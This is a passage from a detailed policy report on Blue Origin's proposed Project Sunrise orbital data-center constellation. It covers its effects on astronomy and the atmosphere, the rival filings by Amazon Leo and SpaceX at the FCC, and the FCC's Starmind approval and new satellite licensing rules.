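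*Rings in the Sky* (Boley, Lawler and Rein, 2026) simulated Project Sunrise and two rival constellations. In the simulations, satellites seen from middle latitudes are highest at around 6 p.m. and 6 a.m., when the sky is light in summer but dark or nearly dark in winter. Beyond 60 degrees north or south, some are in view throughout the winter night. The society's claim therefore holds for the Arctic and for Antarctic research stations, but not for most large telescopes.

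Boley and colleagues also infer from Blue Origin's sample orbits that the planes would alternate in direction, with half the satellites traveling north at dawn and the other half at dusk. If so, satellites in neighboring planes would cross in opposite directions, separated only by altitude, and the society's warning about criss-crossing orbits would also apply within the constellation.

### How bright they would look

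Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes, a scale on which lower numbers are brighter and five magnitudes are a factor of 100. People with good eyesight can see stars to about magnitude 6 or 7 in a very dark place, and to about 5 under moderate light pollution. Boley and colleagues counted the satellites visible from 30 degrees north at 6 p.m. in midwinter:

| Brighter than magnitude | Sunrise satellites | Stars |
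|---|---|---|
| 0 | 280 | 1 at most |
| 3 | 4,400 | 56 |
| 5 | 7,100 | 500 |
| 7 | 8,000 | 4,000 |

Blue Origin has not published the satellites' size, so Boley and colleagues used 800 square meters, SpaceX's figure for its own data-center satellites. A one-tonne satellite with 140 square meters of panels would be 1.9 magnitudes fainter than one that size. Even with these smaller satellites, about 4,400 would be brighter than magnitude 5, nearly nine times the number of stars that bright.

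The International Astronomical Union (IAU) recommends that satellites stay below 600 km and be fainter than magnitude 7. The brightness limit is stricter above 550 km because a higher satellite crosses an image more slowly and leaves more light on each pixel. At 1,000 km, the limit is magnitude 7.65. More than 90% of Blue Origin's altitude range is above 600 km.

Boley and colleagues treat each satellite as a dull sphere that reflects 20% of the sunlight. For a satellite directly overhead at dusk, their model reduces to:

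magnitude = 8.05 − 2.5 log₁₀ *A* + 5 log₁₀ (*R* / 1,000 km)

Here *A* is the satellite's area in square meters and *R* is its distance. At 1,000 km, this gives:

| Satellite | Area | Magnitude | Brightness compared with the IAU limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kW, panels only | 56 m² | 3.7 | 40 times |
| 25 kW, panels only | 140 m² | 2.7 | 100 times |
| 100 kW, panels only | 564 m² | 1.2 | 390 times |
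| SpaceX's design | 800 m² | 0.8 | 550 times |

These figures are probably too high. AST SpaceMobile's BlueBird satellites have antennas of 223 square meters, and the formula gives them a magnitude of 0.9 at 550 km. *Large or bright satellite constellations* (Hainaut, 2026) reports a measured magnitude of 3.1, which is about eight times fainter. A flat panel facing the Sun reflects most of its light back toward the day side, and many observers on the night side would see only its unlit back. At the measured magnitude, BlueBird satellites are still 36 times brighter than the limit.

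### The effect on telescope images

The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile is especially vulnerable because it repeatedly photographs large areas of sky with an extremely sensitive camera. A bright satellite can saturate the camera's detectors and create false trails beside the real one. In *The Impact of Orbital Data Centers on the NSF-DOE Vera C. Rubin*, Jangid, Rawls and colleagues (2026) simulated a year of Rubin observations with about a million satellites in orbit, based on SpaceX's plan. An average of about 20% of exposures over the year had at least one streak from a sunlit satellite, but on some nights more than 80% did.

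Another run of the simulation had a tenth as many satellites. About 50,000, close to the 51,600 Blue Origin wants, were in sun-synchronous orbits, and another 50,000 were in orbits closer to the equator.

| | One million satellites | 100,000 satellites |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlit streaks per night | 60,000 | 6,000 |
| Exposures that lost some pixels | 17.8% | 17.6% |
| Average pixels lost at twilight | 6.9% | 2.3% |

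The share of damaged exposures hardly changed because the satellites are concentrated in the same part of the sky. With a million satellites, a typical twilight exposure had about 100 streaks, so removing 90% of them still left about ten.

The smaller case is the closest available test of Project Sunrise's effect on Rubin, but it assumes 400-kilowatt satellites, which are probably much larger than Blue Origin's would be. It suggests that Rubin could continue its survey with modest average losses. Searches for asteroids near the Sun would be affected most, because they depend on twilight observations. Rubin typically needs six observations to identify a new solar system object, and a satellite streak can spoil any of them.

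*Impact of Satellite Constellations on Observations with the 80-cm Telescope* (2026) reports that satellite trails are becoming more common at China's Xinglong Observatory but have not severely affected its work so far.

Telescopes in low orbit can fare worse, because satellites above them may be in view at any hour. *Satellite Streaks in HETDEX* (2026) cites observations from NASA's SPHEREx telescope in which 73.3% of exposures contained satellite trails, with an average of 2.18 trails per exposure. SPHEREx flies in a dawn-dusk orbit within Blue Origin's altitude range. The paper also cites a forecast that all the proposed constellations together could spoil more than a third of Hubble's exposures and over 96% of those from newer space telescopes.

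### Infrared and radio interference

The American Astronomical Society warns that the satellites' radiators would create an infrared background bright enough to blind sensitive instruments. A radiator at 57 °C glows most strongly at a wavelength of about 9 micrometers. Air is fairly transparent at that wavelength, and astronomers use it to study cool objects such as dust around young stars. Unlike reflected sunlight, this glow continues while a satellite is in the Earth's shadow.

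Most of the heat would come from the solar panels. A satellite with 140 square meters of panels intercepts about 190 kilowatts of sunlight, but only about 25 kilowatts reaches the chips and then the radiators. If 8,000 such satellites were above the horizon at an average distance of 2,000 km, and each gave off all 190 kilowatts as heat, an observatory would receive about 0.00003 watts per square meter. Even at the wavelengths where air is clearest, the sky above a high, dry site gives off a few watts per square meter, so the satellites would hardly change the infrared background on the ground. Each one could still leave a bright trail, and cold telescopes in space would be more exposed because they have no warm air in front of them. Neither Jangid and colleagues nor Boley and colleagues modeled these effects.

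The satellites could interfere with radio telescopes through harmonics, which are weak signals that a transmitter produces at multiples of its intended frequency. Blue Origin's downlink at 18.8–19.3 GHz would have a fourth harmonic at 75.2–77.2 GHz, which overlaps a band that radio astronomers use. Filters can suppress harmonics, and the risk would be small if the satellites rarely used their radios, but the application is inconsistent about how often they would.

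Leakage from the electronics would be harder to avoid, because the computers would run all the time. Researchers using LOFAR, a European radio telescope, detected such emissions from Starlink satellites in 2023 and 2024. DarkSky International and two other groups cite this work in their *Petition to Initiate Programmatic Environmental Impact Statement* (2026). Metal shielding could reduce the leakage. The society doesn't estimate how strong the leakage would be, and Blue Origin hasn't published a design from which to calculate it.

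### What re-entry leaves in the atmosphere

Replacing all 51,600 satellites every five years would cause 10,320 tonnes of satellites to re-enter the atmosphere each year if each weighed one tonne, or 51,600 tonnes if each weighed five. At 258 launches a year, New Glenn's 28-tonne upper stages would add another 7,200 tonnes a year unless Blue Origin left them in orbit.

Estimates of how much natural material enters the atmosphere from space vary widely, but many are around 10,000 to 15,000 tonnes a year. The one-tonne satellites and their rocket stages would roughly match or exceed that amount.

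Meteoroids are only about 1% aluminum, so they bring 100 to 150 tonnes of it into the atmosphere each year. If the satellites were 30% aluminum, they would bring in about 3,100 tonnes a year, at least 20 times as much. Burning all of that would produce about 5,800 tonnes of aluminum oxide, or alumina. The real amount would be lower, because some of the metal would reach the ground or fall as large droplets. The petition cites an estimate that about 40% of a satellite's mass can survive re-entry, which would reduce the alumina to about 3,500 tonnes.

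Fine alumina particles can drift down into the ozone layer over years or decades. Much of the chlorine there is in compounds that do not attack ozone. On the surface of a particle, two of these compounds can react and release chlorine gas, which sunlight splits into atoms that destroy ozone. The reaction does not consume the particle, so it can happen there again. Alumina also reflects sunlight, which tends to cool the air below. The American Astronomical Society says the particles could also seed clouds and make the upper atmosphere less transparent to telescopes.

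Researchers have already found traces of spacecraft at these heights. The petition cites Murphy and colleagues, who detected metals from re-entry in stratospheric particles in 2023, and Wing and colleagues, who measured a lithium plume from a single Falcon 9 upper stage. But these measurements do not show how much ozone a given mass of satellites would destroy. That depends on the size of the particles, how quickly they sink, and how reactive they remain after acids in the stratosphere coat them.

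### Rocket exhaust

Rockets that burn carbon-based fuel release soot directly into the stratosphere, where it can stay for years because no rain washes it out. Soot absorbs sunlight, so it warms the air around it and shades the ground. The petition cites a 2010 calculation by Ross and colleagues that 1,000 launches a year for a decade would affect the Earth's energy balance about as much as ordinary air travel.

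Project Sunrise would need about a quarter as many launches as Ross and colleagues modeled if its satellites weigh one tonne each, and nearly 30% more if they weigh five tonnes. But Ross and colleagues modeled a sooty engine for short suborbital flights. New Glenn's first stage burns methane, which usually makes less soot, and its upper stage burns hydrogen, which makes none. Scientists have too few measurements of large methane rockets in flight to say how much soot they leave. Rockets and re-entering spacecraft also heat the air, producing nitrogen oxides, which destroy ozone too.

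### The demand for an environmental review

DarkSky International, which campaigns against light pollution, told the FCC in April 2026 that Project Sunrise would "permanently alter" the night sky, SatNews reports. The Center for Space Environmentalism asked for a full environmental impact statement before any approval.

On July 8, Earthjustice filed the petition on behalf of DarkSky and two other groups, seeking a pause in licensing and a joint review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), a 1970 law that requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions before making them. The review could compare smaller constellations and different orbits, and consider conditions such as a limit on the satellites' brightness, caps on radio leakage and approval in stages.

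Under rules dating from 1986, the FCC presumes that its licenses have no significant effect on the environment. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FCC had not explained why this presumption was suitable for large constellations. The FCC has since proposed to exempt space operations altogether from review under the National Environmental Policy Act, because the act does not cover decisions whose effects are "entirely outside of the jurisdiction of the United States". The petitioners answer that reflected light, falling debris and ozone loss would all affect people in the United States.

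The word "entirely" favors the petitioners, but the Supreme Court told judges in 2025 to give agencies broad discretion over NEPA reviews. *Orbital Data Centers Could Put National Environmental Policy Act to the Test* (2026), from the law firm Morgan Lewis, calls the legal question novel. In an early sign against the petitioners, the FCC's Space Bureau decided the day after they filed that a Reflect Orbital satellite was outside NEPA's scope, according to DarkSky. That company's mirrors would have more direct effects on the ground than a data center would.

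The petition's concerns about ozone and astronomy deserve study. Its warnings about cancer, sleep and wildlife are weaker because they rely largely on research into artificial light on the ground, which can be far brighter. Hainaut calculates that 60,000 satellites within the IAU brightness limit would add only about 0.01% to the natural brightness of a dark sky. If Sunrise satellites were 100 times brighter than the limit, their scattered light would add roughly 1%, which would concern a leading observatory but is unlikely to affect people's sleep.

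### What Blue Origin has promised

According to the petition, Blue Origin's technical annex contains three sentences on the subject. In the annex, the company promises to design and operate the satellites to "minimize impacts on the astronomy community". In a May 28 reply to critics, it said it had made several commitments to astronomers and was exploring a "multi-faceted approach" to making the satellites less visible, but it gave no target magnitude or technical details.

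Other companies have made their satellites dimmer by changing the design. SpaceX fitted early Starlink satellites with sunshades that cut their brightness to roughly a third, then replaced the shades with mirror-like surfaces that reflect sunlight away from the Earth. It also adjusts the angle of the solar panels. Some operators have signed coordination agreements with the US National Science Foundation, which funds many American observatories. But Boley and colleagues report that satellites generally remain much brighter than the IAU limit, and some companies that once aimed for magnitude 7 now call it unrealistic.

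A dawn-dusk orbit would give Blue Origin some advantages in dimming its satellites, because it could point the panels straight at the Sun and keep the radiators edge-on to it. Jangid and colleagues assumed panels tilted 20 degrees toward the Earth, which makes bright flashes more likely. But a satellite that lost control would tumble and flash unpredictably. Dark coatings would also absorb more sunlight, making the satellite hotter and brighter in the infrared.

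Hainaut advises keeping the total number of satellites below about 100,000, even if every one meets the brightness limit. Project Sunrise and the roughly 15,000 satellites now working would stay below that number, but adding Starmind, which SpaceX now has approval for, would push the total above it.

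## Why did Amazon attack SpaceX's plan, and do its objections apply to Project Sunrise?

Amazon Leo, Amazon's satellite internet unit, asked the FCC in March 2026 to dismiss SpaceX's application for Starmind. It argued that SpaceX had supplied too little detail and could not launch a million satellites in any reasonable time. Its complaints about missing detail and waivers apply to Project Sunrise at least as strongly, but its complaint about launches is much weaker against 51,600 satellites. Blue Origin also filed comments on Starmind, though they were not a petition to deny it.

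### Amazon Leo's petition

Amazon Leo (2026) petitioned the FCC on March 6 to dismiss SpaceX's application as incomplete and let the company file a better one later. If the FCC considered the plan, Amazon Leo wanted the commissioners to decide the case themselves, after weighing the effects on competition and safety.

SpaceX had entered partial data for three sample satellites, or 0.0003% of the constellation. According to Amazon Leo, it left out the satellites' size, the full set of orbital planes and the number of satellites in each. SpaceX wanted to use altitudes from 500 to 2,000 km, with another 100 km of tolerance at each end, which covers nearly all of low Earth orbit. SpaceX blamed some of the missing data on the limits of Schedule S, the FCC's online form. Amazon Leo replied that applicants normally attach spreadsheets when the form can't hold all their data, and that SpaceX had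 supplemented the form in 2023.

SpaceX wrote more than ten pages on debris, but Amazon Leo complained that most of them repeated the FCC's rules. SpaceX did not estimate the risk of collisions with neighboring operators or say how much fuel it would reserve for disposal. It listed several ways to dispose of satellites, including moving them to orbits above 2,000 km, but did not say which it would use at which altitude. Even if SpaceX met the 99% disposal success standard that Amazon Leo cites from the FCC's rules, 10,000 satellites would be left behind.

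Amazon Leo also objected to SpaceX's request to waive the deployment milestones and the bond. Without them, SpaceX would face no penalty for launching only a few of the "up to" a million satellites it had requested. Ten days before applying, SpaceX had told the FCC in a separate proceeding that bonds should be large enough to deter speculative applications and that the agency should enforce milestones strictly.

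Amazon Leo argued that even an unrealistic application could do harm, because other operators would have to plan around satellites that might never launch. It also argued that if SpaceX did build the constellation, rockets would have fewer safe times to launch through it, and SpaceX would become a "gatekeeper to space".

SpaceX said Amazon contradicted itself by calling the plan both speculative and a threat to competition. The two claims are compatible, since a license can complicate other companies' plans even if the holder never uses it. But SpaceX asked for no protected frequencies or exclusive orbits, so an unused license would harm other companies by creating uncertainty rather than by excluding them.

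### The launch calculation

Amazon Leo's best-known claim was that Starmind would take centuries to deploy. It took the number of satellites launched worldwide in 2025, a record 4,526, and divided:

1,000,000 ÷ 4,526 = 221 years

If each satellite lasted five years, SpaceX would also have to replace 200,000 a year, or 44 times the 2025 total. The same method gives much smaller numbers for Project Sunrise:

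| | Starmind | Project Sunrise |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites requested | 1,000,000 | 51,600 |
| Time to launch them all at the world's 2025 rate | 221 years | 11.4 years |
| Satellites per year to deploy half in six years | 83,300 | 4,300 |
| The same, compared with the 2025 world total | 18 times | 0.95 times |
| Replacements per year with a five-year life | 200,000 | 10,320 |
| The same, compared with the 2025 world total | 44 times | 2.3 times |

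The calculation assumes that the launch rate never rises, which is unlikely. If the world launched 4,526 satellites in the first year and 20% more each year after that, it would have launched 51,600 after six or seven years and a million after about 21, not counting replacements. The calculation also leaves out mass, and a data-center satellite could be much heavier than the typical satellite launched in 2025.

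More importantly, the method assumes that one company could use every rocket in the world. If each satellite weighed one tonne, Blue Origin would need about 108 years to launch its constellation on its own rockets at its licensed rate of 12 flights a year. SpaceX would need roughly 350 years to launch a million satellites of that weight at its 2025 Falcon rate. This reduces the 19-fold difference between the two plans to about threefold. Both companies are counting on a large increase in launches, SpaceX with Starship and Blue Origin with New Glenn.

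### Carr's reply and Amazon Leo's own deadline

On March 11, FCC chairman Brendan Carr wrote that Amazon "should focus on" the roughly 1,000 satellites it would be short at its own deadline. Via Satellite (2026) reported that Amazon Leo then had 212 satellites in orbit.

Amazon Leo's first license, granted in July 2020, required 1,616 working satellites by July 30, 2026. On January 30 of that year, the same day SpaceX applied for Starmind, Amazon Leo told the FCC it expected to have about 700 by the deadline and asked for two more years or a waiver. It blamed a shortage of rockets, bad weather, technical problems and government launches that took priority over its own.

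The FCC's Space Bureau granted a limited waiver on June 5. Normally Amazon Leo would have lost permission for every satellite not in orbit at the deadline. The FCC's *Application for Extension or Waiver of the Milestone Deadline* (2026) lets it continue, with these conditions:

- Amazon Leo must still have all 3,232 satellites working by July 30, 2029.
- Satellites launched after July 30, 2026 temporarily lose their priority over later systems in the same frequencies. They regain it on March 30, 2028, or earlier if Amazon Leo gets half the constellation into orbit.
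- Amazon Leo can bring that date forward to October 30, 2027 by certifying that it has built enough satellites to reach the halfway mark and booked the rockets to launch them.
- It must forfeit its bond if it misses the deadline, because it did not ask the FCC to waive that penalty.

Starting from 700 satellites, Amazon Leo would have to launch about 16 a week for three years to meet the final deadline. It says it can build 30 a week, so rockets are more likely to limit it than satellite production.

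SpaceX had opposed the request. It wanted Amazon Leo's late satellites moved to a new processing round, behind systems that the FCC had already approved, but it did not object to Amazon Leo launching more satellites.

Carr's reply was a fair comment on Amazon's credibility, since Amazon Leo was seeking relief from milestones while criticizing SpaceX for doing the same. But Amazon Leo's delays have no bearing on whether SpaceX's application is complete. Carr also leads the agency that had to rule on the petition, and he commented five days before SpaceX's formal response was due.

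Amazon Leo asked for relief after it had spent more than $10 billion and launched its first satellites, and the FCC cited that investment as a reason for the waiver. SpaceX and Blue Origin each asked for an exemption before finishing a design. But Amazon Leo holds priority rights to frequencies, so its delays can affect other users of the band. Starmind and Project Sunrise would have no such rights, so the FCC has less reason to hold them to a deadline.

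### Who filed what?

| Date in 2026 | Company | Filing | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 30 | SpaceX | Application | Starmind |
| January 30 | Amazon Leo | Request for an extension or waiver | Its own July deadline |
| March 6 | Amazon Leo | Petition to deny | Starmind |
| March 6 | Blue Origin | Comments | Starmind |
| March 9 | SpaceX | Comments in opposition | Amazon Leo's July deadline |
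| March 16 | SpaceX | Response to petitions and comments | Starmind |
| March 19 | Blue Origin | Application | Project Sunrise |
| About March 20 | SpaceX | Letter submitting Amazon Leo's petition | Project Sunrise |

Several reports confuse the March 6 filings. RCR Wireless states that Blue Origin asked the FCC to deny SpaceX's application, but the words it quotes come from Amazon Leo. *Bezos wants 51,600 data satellites* (Forrester, 2026) attributes the criticism to Bezos himself.

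HotHardware's *Blue Origin To Challenge SpaceX In High-Stakes Data Center Race In Space* also reports that Blue Origin urged the FCC to dismiss SpaceX's "disproportionate" plan. The article probably draws on something Blue Origin wrote, since Blue Origin called the plan "profoundly disproportionate" and the word does not appear in Amazon Leo's petition. Still, the article seems to overstate what Blue Origin asked the FCC to do.

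SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) is the best evidence of what Blue Origin wanted in March. It refers to Blue Origin's filing as comments and to Amazon Leo's as a petition. According to SpaceX, Blue Origin raised concerns about crowded orbits but accepted that several operators can share low Earth orbit. SpaceX also says Blue Origin asked the FCC to state in SpaceX's license that the company has no right to particular orbital shells. SpaceX replied that it had never claimed such a right, and objected that Blue Origin wanted the statement only in SpaceX's license. SpaceX is a rival, not a neutral source, but it had little reason to make Blue Origin sound more moderate than it was.

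SpaceX added to the confusion by writing "Amazon/Blue Origin" throughout its response, as if they were one company. It accused the pair of making "naïve speculative claims that ignore reality" about launches and called Blue Origin Amazon's "sister company".

### How SpaceX answered Amazon Leo

SpaceX said it had launched more than 10,000 Starlink satellites without significantly limiting when rockets could fly, and had moved some of them out of the way of Amazon's launches. It also cited more than 20,000 satellite-years of experience, with only one inactive satellite still in orbit. This record is strong evidence of competence, and Blue Origin has nothing comparable. But most Starlink satellites fly low enough for drag to remove a failed one within a few years, and Amazon Leo was right that a new satellite design could be less reliable.

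SpaceX also calculated that Starmind would occupy only 0.005% of the space between altitudes of 500 and 2,000 km, based on a tube 1 km wide around each orbit in a sample layout. The arithmetic is correct. The layout has 1,544 orbital planes, each about 45,000 km around, so the tubes would contain about 55 million of the region's 1.1 trillion cubic kilometers. By the same method, Project Sunrise would occupy less than 0.001% of its own altitude range.

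This figure is a poor measure of safety, however, because debris and other companies' satellites would keep crossing the tubes. The spacing between satellites within each tube matters more. Half of the satellites in SpaceX's layout would fly in 44 sun-synchronous planes, with more than 11,000 in each. They would be about 4 km apart, so one would pass any given point about every half second. Project Sunrise's satellites would be at least ten times as far apart.

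### SpaceX's letter about Project Sunrise

SpaceX responded to Blue Origin's application with a letter that *SpaceX takes aim at Amazon's satellite datacenter objection* (2026) dates to Friday, March 20, the day after Blue Origin filed. The letter came from Cecilia Tenge-Rietberg, the SpaceX policy manager who had signed the March 16 response. SpaceX submitted Amazon Leo's petition for the record and asked the FCC to apply the petition's "substantive and procedural arguments" to Blue Origin, so that both applications would be treated consistently.

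Payload's *SpaceX v. Amazon Heats Up at the FCC* reports that SpaceX called the two plans "similarly situated", a legal term for cases that deserve the same treatment. RCR Wireless attributes the phrase to Blue Origin, which is probably a mistake.

In the passage GeekWire quotes from the letter, SpaceX asks for equal treatment, not a denial, though some coverage calls the letter an objection. Four days earlier, SpaceX had told the FCC that Amazon Leo's arguments were baseless, so it could hardly have adopted them. The letter would help SpaceX either way. If the FCC accepted the arguments, Blue Origin would also have to start again. If the FCC wanted to approve Project Sunrise, it would find it harder to use the same arguments against Starmind.

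### Do the objections apply to Project Sunrise?

| Objection | Starmind | Project Sunrise | Stronger against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical detail | Three sample satellites and a representative layout | Sample orbits, with no count of satellites by altitude | Project Sunrise |
| Launch rate | 221 years at the world's 2025 rate | 11.4 years | Starmind |
| Milestones and bond | Asked to be exempt from both | Asked to be exempt from both | Neither |
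| Debris | Over ten pages, but no settled disposal method. 10,000 failures at 99% reliability | Re-entry promised, but no full plan. 516 failures at 99% reliability | Starmind on scale, Project Sunrise on detail |
| Spectrum | 1,500 MHz, unprotected, with no ITU filing when it applied | 1,000 MHz, unprotected, with no ITU filing when it applied | Neither, or slightly Starmind |

Blue Origin's best argument for different treatment is that Project Sunrise is much smaller. Starmind would have 19 times as many satellites, and the most serious harms Amazon Leo described depend on that number. A million satellites across nearly all of low Earth orbit could affect almost every other operator. Project Sunrise would use only sun-synchronous orbits, while about half of Starmind's satellites would fly at an inclination of around 30 degrees. Blue Origin also plans to dispose of its satellites by re-entry,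 so it would avoid Amazon Leo's complaint about leaving dead satellites in higher orbits.

The case for treating the two applications equally is stronger on completeness, because the FCC's filing requirements do not depend on the size of the constellation. Amazon Leo based its call for dismissal on section 25.112, the completeness rule that Blue Origin asked the FCC to waive in part. SpaceX did not ask for that waiver, according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). SpaceX's sample layout also accounts for 998,240 satellites by altitude, inclination and plane, which is more detail than Blue Origin provided for a much smaller system.

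Project Sunrise is small only in comparison with Starmind. It would have 16 times as many satellites as the Amazon Leo constellation, which is behind schedule. To deploy half of it in six years, Blue Origin would have to launch almost as many satellites each year as the whole world did in 2025. Groups with no stake in the rivalry have also objected to both plans. The American Astronomical Society asked the FCC to deny both, and Secure World Foundation argued that the SpaceX, Starcloud and Blue Origin applications all need closer scrutiny than a routine satellite license.

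To treat both companies consistently, the FCC would therefore need to ask them for the same kinds of information and judge each constellation's physical risks according to its size. It could still reach different decisions on the two applications.

### Were Amazon and Blue Origin inconsistent?

Philip Johnston of Starcloud joked that Bezos's companies had opposed SpaceX's filing and then filed "the exact same thing". The joke depends on treating Amazon and Blue Origin as one company. Amazon has not applied for an orbital data center, so it did not contradict itself by opposing one. It also had its own reasons to object. Amazon Leo's satellites have to share low Earth orbit with SpaceX's, the two companies compete to sell satellite internet, and Amazon's cloud business could lose customers to cheap computing in orbit. A delay to Starmind would help Amazon in all three areas, which is a reason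 to check its arguments but not to dismiss them.

Blue Origin's position is harder to defend, but not clearly contradictory. A company can call a million satellites disproportionate and still believe 51,600 are reasonable. Blue Origin's request for a statement about orbital rights would be consistent if it accepted the same statement in its own license. It would have a much weaker case for complaining that SpaceX's plans lacked detail.

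SpaceX is open to a similar charge, since it praised milestones and bonds in January and ten days later asked to be exempt from both. It could reasonably answer that its January comments were partly about protecting the processing rounds that give companies priority in a band, and that it wanted no priority for Starmind. Blue Origin makes nearly the same argument for Project Sunrise, so SpaceX could not easily attack Blue Origin's waiver requests without weakening its own.

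To be consistent, Amazon would have to hold Blue Origin to the standard it set for SpaceX, but it has good commercial reasons not to. When Amazon Leo filed the petition, it already needed Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket to launch its satellites, and Amazon has since bought a stake in Blue Origin.

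## What does the FCC's approval of SpaceX's Starmind mean for Project Sunrise?

The approval makes it likely that the FCC will license at least part of Project Sunrise. The agency gave SpaceX the same backup radio frequencies that Blue Origin wants, set much later deadlines than its old rules required, and did no environmental review. But it approved Starmind only up to 1,002 km, and SpaceX had supplied more technical information than Blue Origin has. Blue Origin's higher orbits and missing debris plan are therefore the most likely obstacles to approval.

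### Where Project Sunrise stands

The FCC accepted Blue Origin's application for review on April 17, 2026, and news coverage had reported no decision by early December. As of November 25, SpaceX was the only company with an approved orbital data center, according to Smith's *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026). Secure World Foundation lists nine companies with such plans, and the five American ones all need FCC approval. *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the agency is still reviewing other proposals and intends to decide them under its regular procedures.

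The FCC approved SpaceX's application 294 days after accepting it for review. The same wait would give Blue Origin a decision in early February 2027, but one case is a weak basis for a forecast. The FCC can now reuse much of its reasoning from the SpaceX approval, which would save time, but it may need to ask Blue Origin for information that SpaceX had already provided.

The FCC's leaders seem to want SpaceX to have competition. When chairman Brendan Carr announced the approval, he said that Starmind and "competitor constellations" would extend America's lead in AI. In June, the FCC supported its waiver of Amazon Leo's satellite launch deadline by noting that SpaceX was the only company providing broadband to American consumers from low Earth orbit, according to Fierce Network's *FCC waives Amazon Leo's July 2026 satellite launch deadline*.

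### What SpaceX received

The FCC granted part of SpaceX's application, with conditions, and deferred the rest. SpaceX may use the two radio bands that Blue Origin has requested, on the same unprotected basis, to monitor and steer its satellites as a backup and in emergencies. Lasers will be the main link between satellites.

SpaceX asked for orbits between 500 and 2,000 km, but the license allows six combinations of altitude and inclination, with all altitudes between 500 and 1,002 km. The FCC also deferred ruling on SpaceX's plans for disposing of satellites from above 600 km, so SpaceX will presumably need a further decision before it can make full use of the higher orbits.

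SpaceX wanted an exemption from deployment milestones but received a long schedule instead:

| Deadline | Time after approval | Satellites required |
|---|---|---|
| November 25, 2033 | 7 years | 1 |
| November 25, 2035 | 9 years | 100,000 |
| November 25, 2038 | 12 years | 500,000 |
| November 25, 2040 | 14 years | All of them, up to 1,000,000 |

These intervals match those of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). Its rules give an operator seven years to start using its frequencies. The operator must then deploy 10% of its constellation within two years of that deadline, 50% within five and 100% within seven. The ITU counts from the date of the ITU filing, while the FCC counted from the date of the license.

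The schedule starts out easy but becomes extremely demanding. SpaceX could keep its license until late 2035 with one working satellite. If it launched only as fast as the deadlines required, it would have to add 250,000 satellites a year between 2038 and 2040, about 55 times as many as the world launched in 2025.

News coverage of the approval has not described the penalty for missing these dates. In earlier licenses, the FCC has capped a late operator's constellation at the number of satellites working on the deadline. The ITU is more lenient at first. An operator that misses the 10% milestone can keep up to ten times the number of satellites it has deployed, and one that misses the 50% milestone can keep twice the number it has deployed.

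The choice of penalty would greatly affect Blue Origin. If it had 2,400 satellites working when 10% of the constellation was due, the FCC's usual cap would limit it to 2,400, while the ITU's method would allow 24,000. The FCC's new rules also provide for reducing a late operator's priority in its frequencies, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). That reduction would not affect Blue Origin, because it has not asked for priority.

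### How the FCC answered the objections

Amazon Leo, Viasat and the American Astronomical Society opposed Starmind over debris, collisions or harm to astronomy. Amazon Leo had asked the FCC to dismiss the application as incomplete, but the FCC approved a defined set of orbits and deferred what it was not ready to decide. SpaceX will have to meet deadlines after all, which partly addresses Amazon Leo's complaint that the plan was speculative.

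Amazon Leo also wanted the commissioners to decide the case themselves, but FCC staff decided it under delegated authority, as the "DA" prefix in the order's number, DA 26-1273, indicates.

The FCC told the astronomers that effects on astronomy and the environment were outside its jurisdiction. It had prepared the way for this answer by voting on September 30 to exempt satellite licensing from reviews under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), according to SatNews' *FCC Votes to Exempt Satellite Licensing from NEPA Environmental Reviews* (2026). Blue Origin can expect the FCC to give the same answer to most environmental objections to Project Sunrise. However, the FCC could still limit the project's stray emissions to protect radio telescopes, because it clearly has authority over radio interference.

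The American Astronomical Society said it was "disheartened and dismayed" by the decision. It replied that the FCC has to consider optical and infrared astronomy because no other licensing agency can. This is a good reason to give some agency that responsibility, but it does not prove that Congress gave it to the FCC.

The FCC's past practice supports the astronomers more directly. In 2022, it required SpaceX to work with the National Science Foundation to reduce the harm that its second-generation Starlink satellites would do to optical astronomy. The agency also regulates space debris, which, like satellite brightness, is not a radio issue. Courts allow agencies to change their policies but expect them to explain why.

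Critics also dispute the exemption from NEPA because, as the DarkSky petition argues, a constellation's effects would reach people in the United States. Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), one of the petitioners, had already challenged SpaceX's position on NEPA in March. In its *Reply to Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to comments* (2026), the group also denied SpaceX's claim that PEER had asked the FCC to reject Starmind. PEER had asked the agency to follow environmental law before deciding.

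### Could a court overturn the approval?

Opponents normally have 30 days to ask the commissioners to review a staff decision. Here the deadline is December 28, because the thirtieth day is Christmas. Opponents cannot go to court until the commissioners rule, and SpaceX can use its license in the meantime. A ruling can take years; petitions against the FCC's 2022 approval of second-generation Starlink satellites were still pending when the FCC expanded that constellation in January 2026.

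Opponents of earlier Starlink licenses lost in court. Viasat (2021) appealed an order that let SpaceX move satellites to lower orbits, and a federal appeals court ruled against the company in 2022. The court did not decide Viasat's environmental argument, because it found the company's fear of collisions too speculative and its competitive concerns outside the purpose of the National Environmental Policy Act. DarkSky, then called the International Dark-Sky Association, challenged the 2022 license and lost in the same court in 2024.

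A challenge to Starmind would raise the question of whether satellite licensing falls outside NEPA altogether. The judges in the 2024 case did not have to decide that, because they accepted the FCC's conclusion that the license did not need a detailed environmental assessment. DarkSky could therefore make a new argument, though the Supreme Court's 2025 instruction to defer to agencies on environmental reviews would make it harder to win.

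If a court rejected the exemption, the FCC might also have to study Project Sunrise's environmental effects before licensing it, or reconsider a license it had already granted. That could take a year or more, but it would not necessarily change the outcome, because NEPA requires agencies to study environmental harm but does not forbid them to approve a harmful project.

### The new licensing rules

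The Space Modernization Order, which the FCC adopted on July 22, 2026 to create Part 100, gives constellation operators a choice:

| | In a processing round | Outside a round |
|---|---|---|
| Priority in the frequencies | Yes, shared with others in the round | Lower |
| Deployment milestones | Half in six years, all in nine | Longer, in line with the ITU's |
| Bond | $10 million at first, falling to zero at 90% deployment | None |

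Processing rounds are now voluntary and will open automatically each year from January 1 to October 31, in frequency bands that the FCC's Space Bureau announces. Greenberg Traurig's *FCC Space Modernization Series Part 1* explains that the bond, which used to grow over time, now starts high and shrinks as the operator launches satellites.

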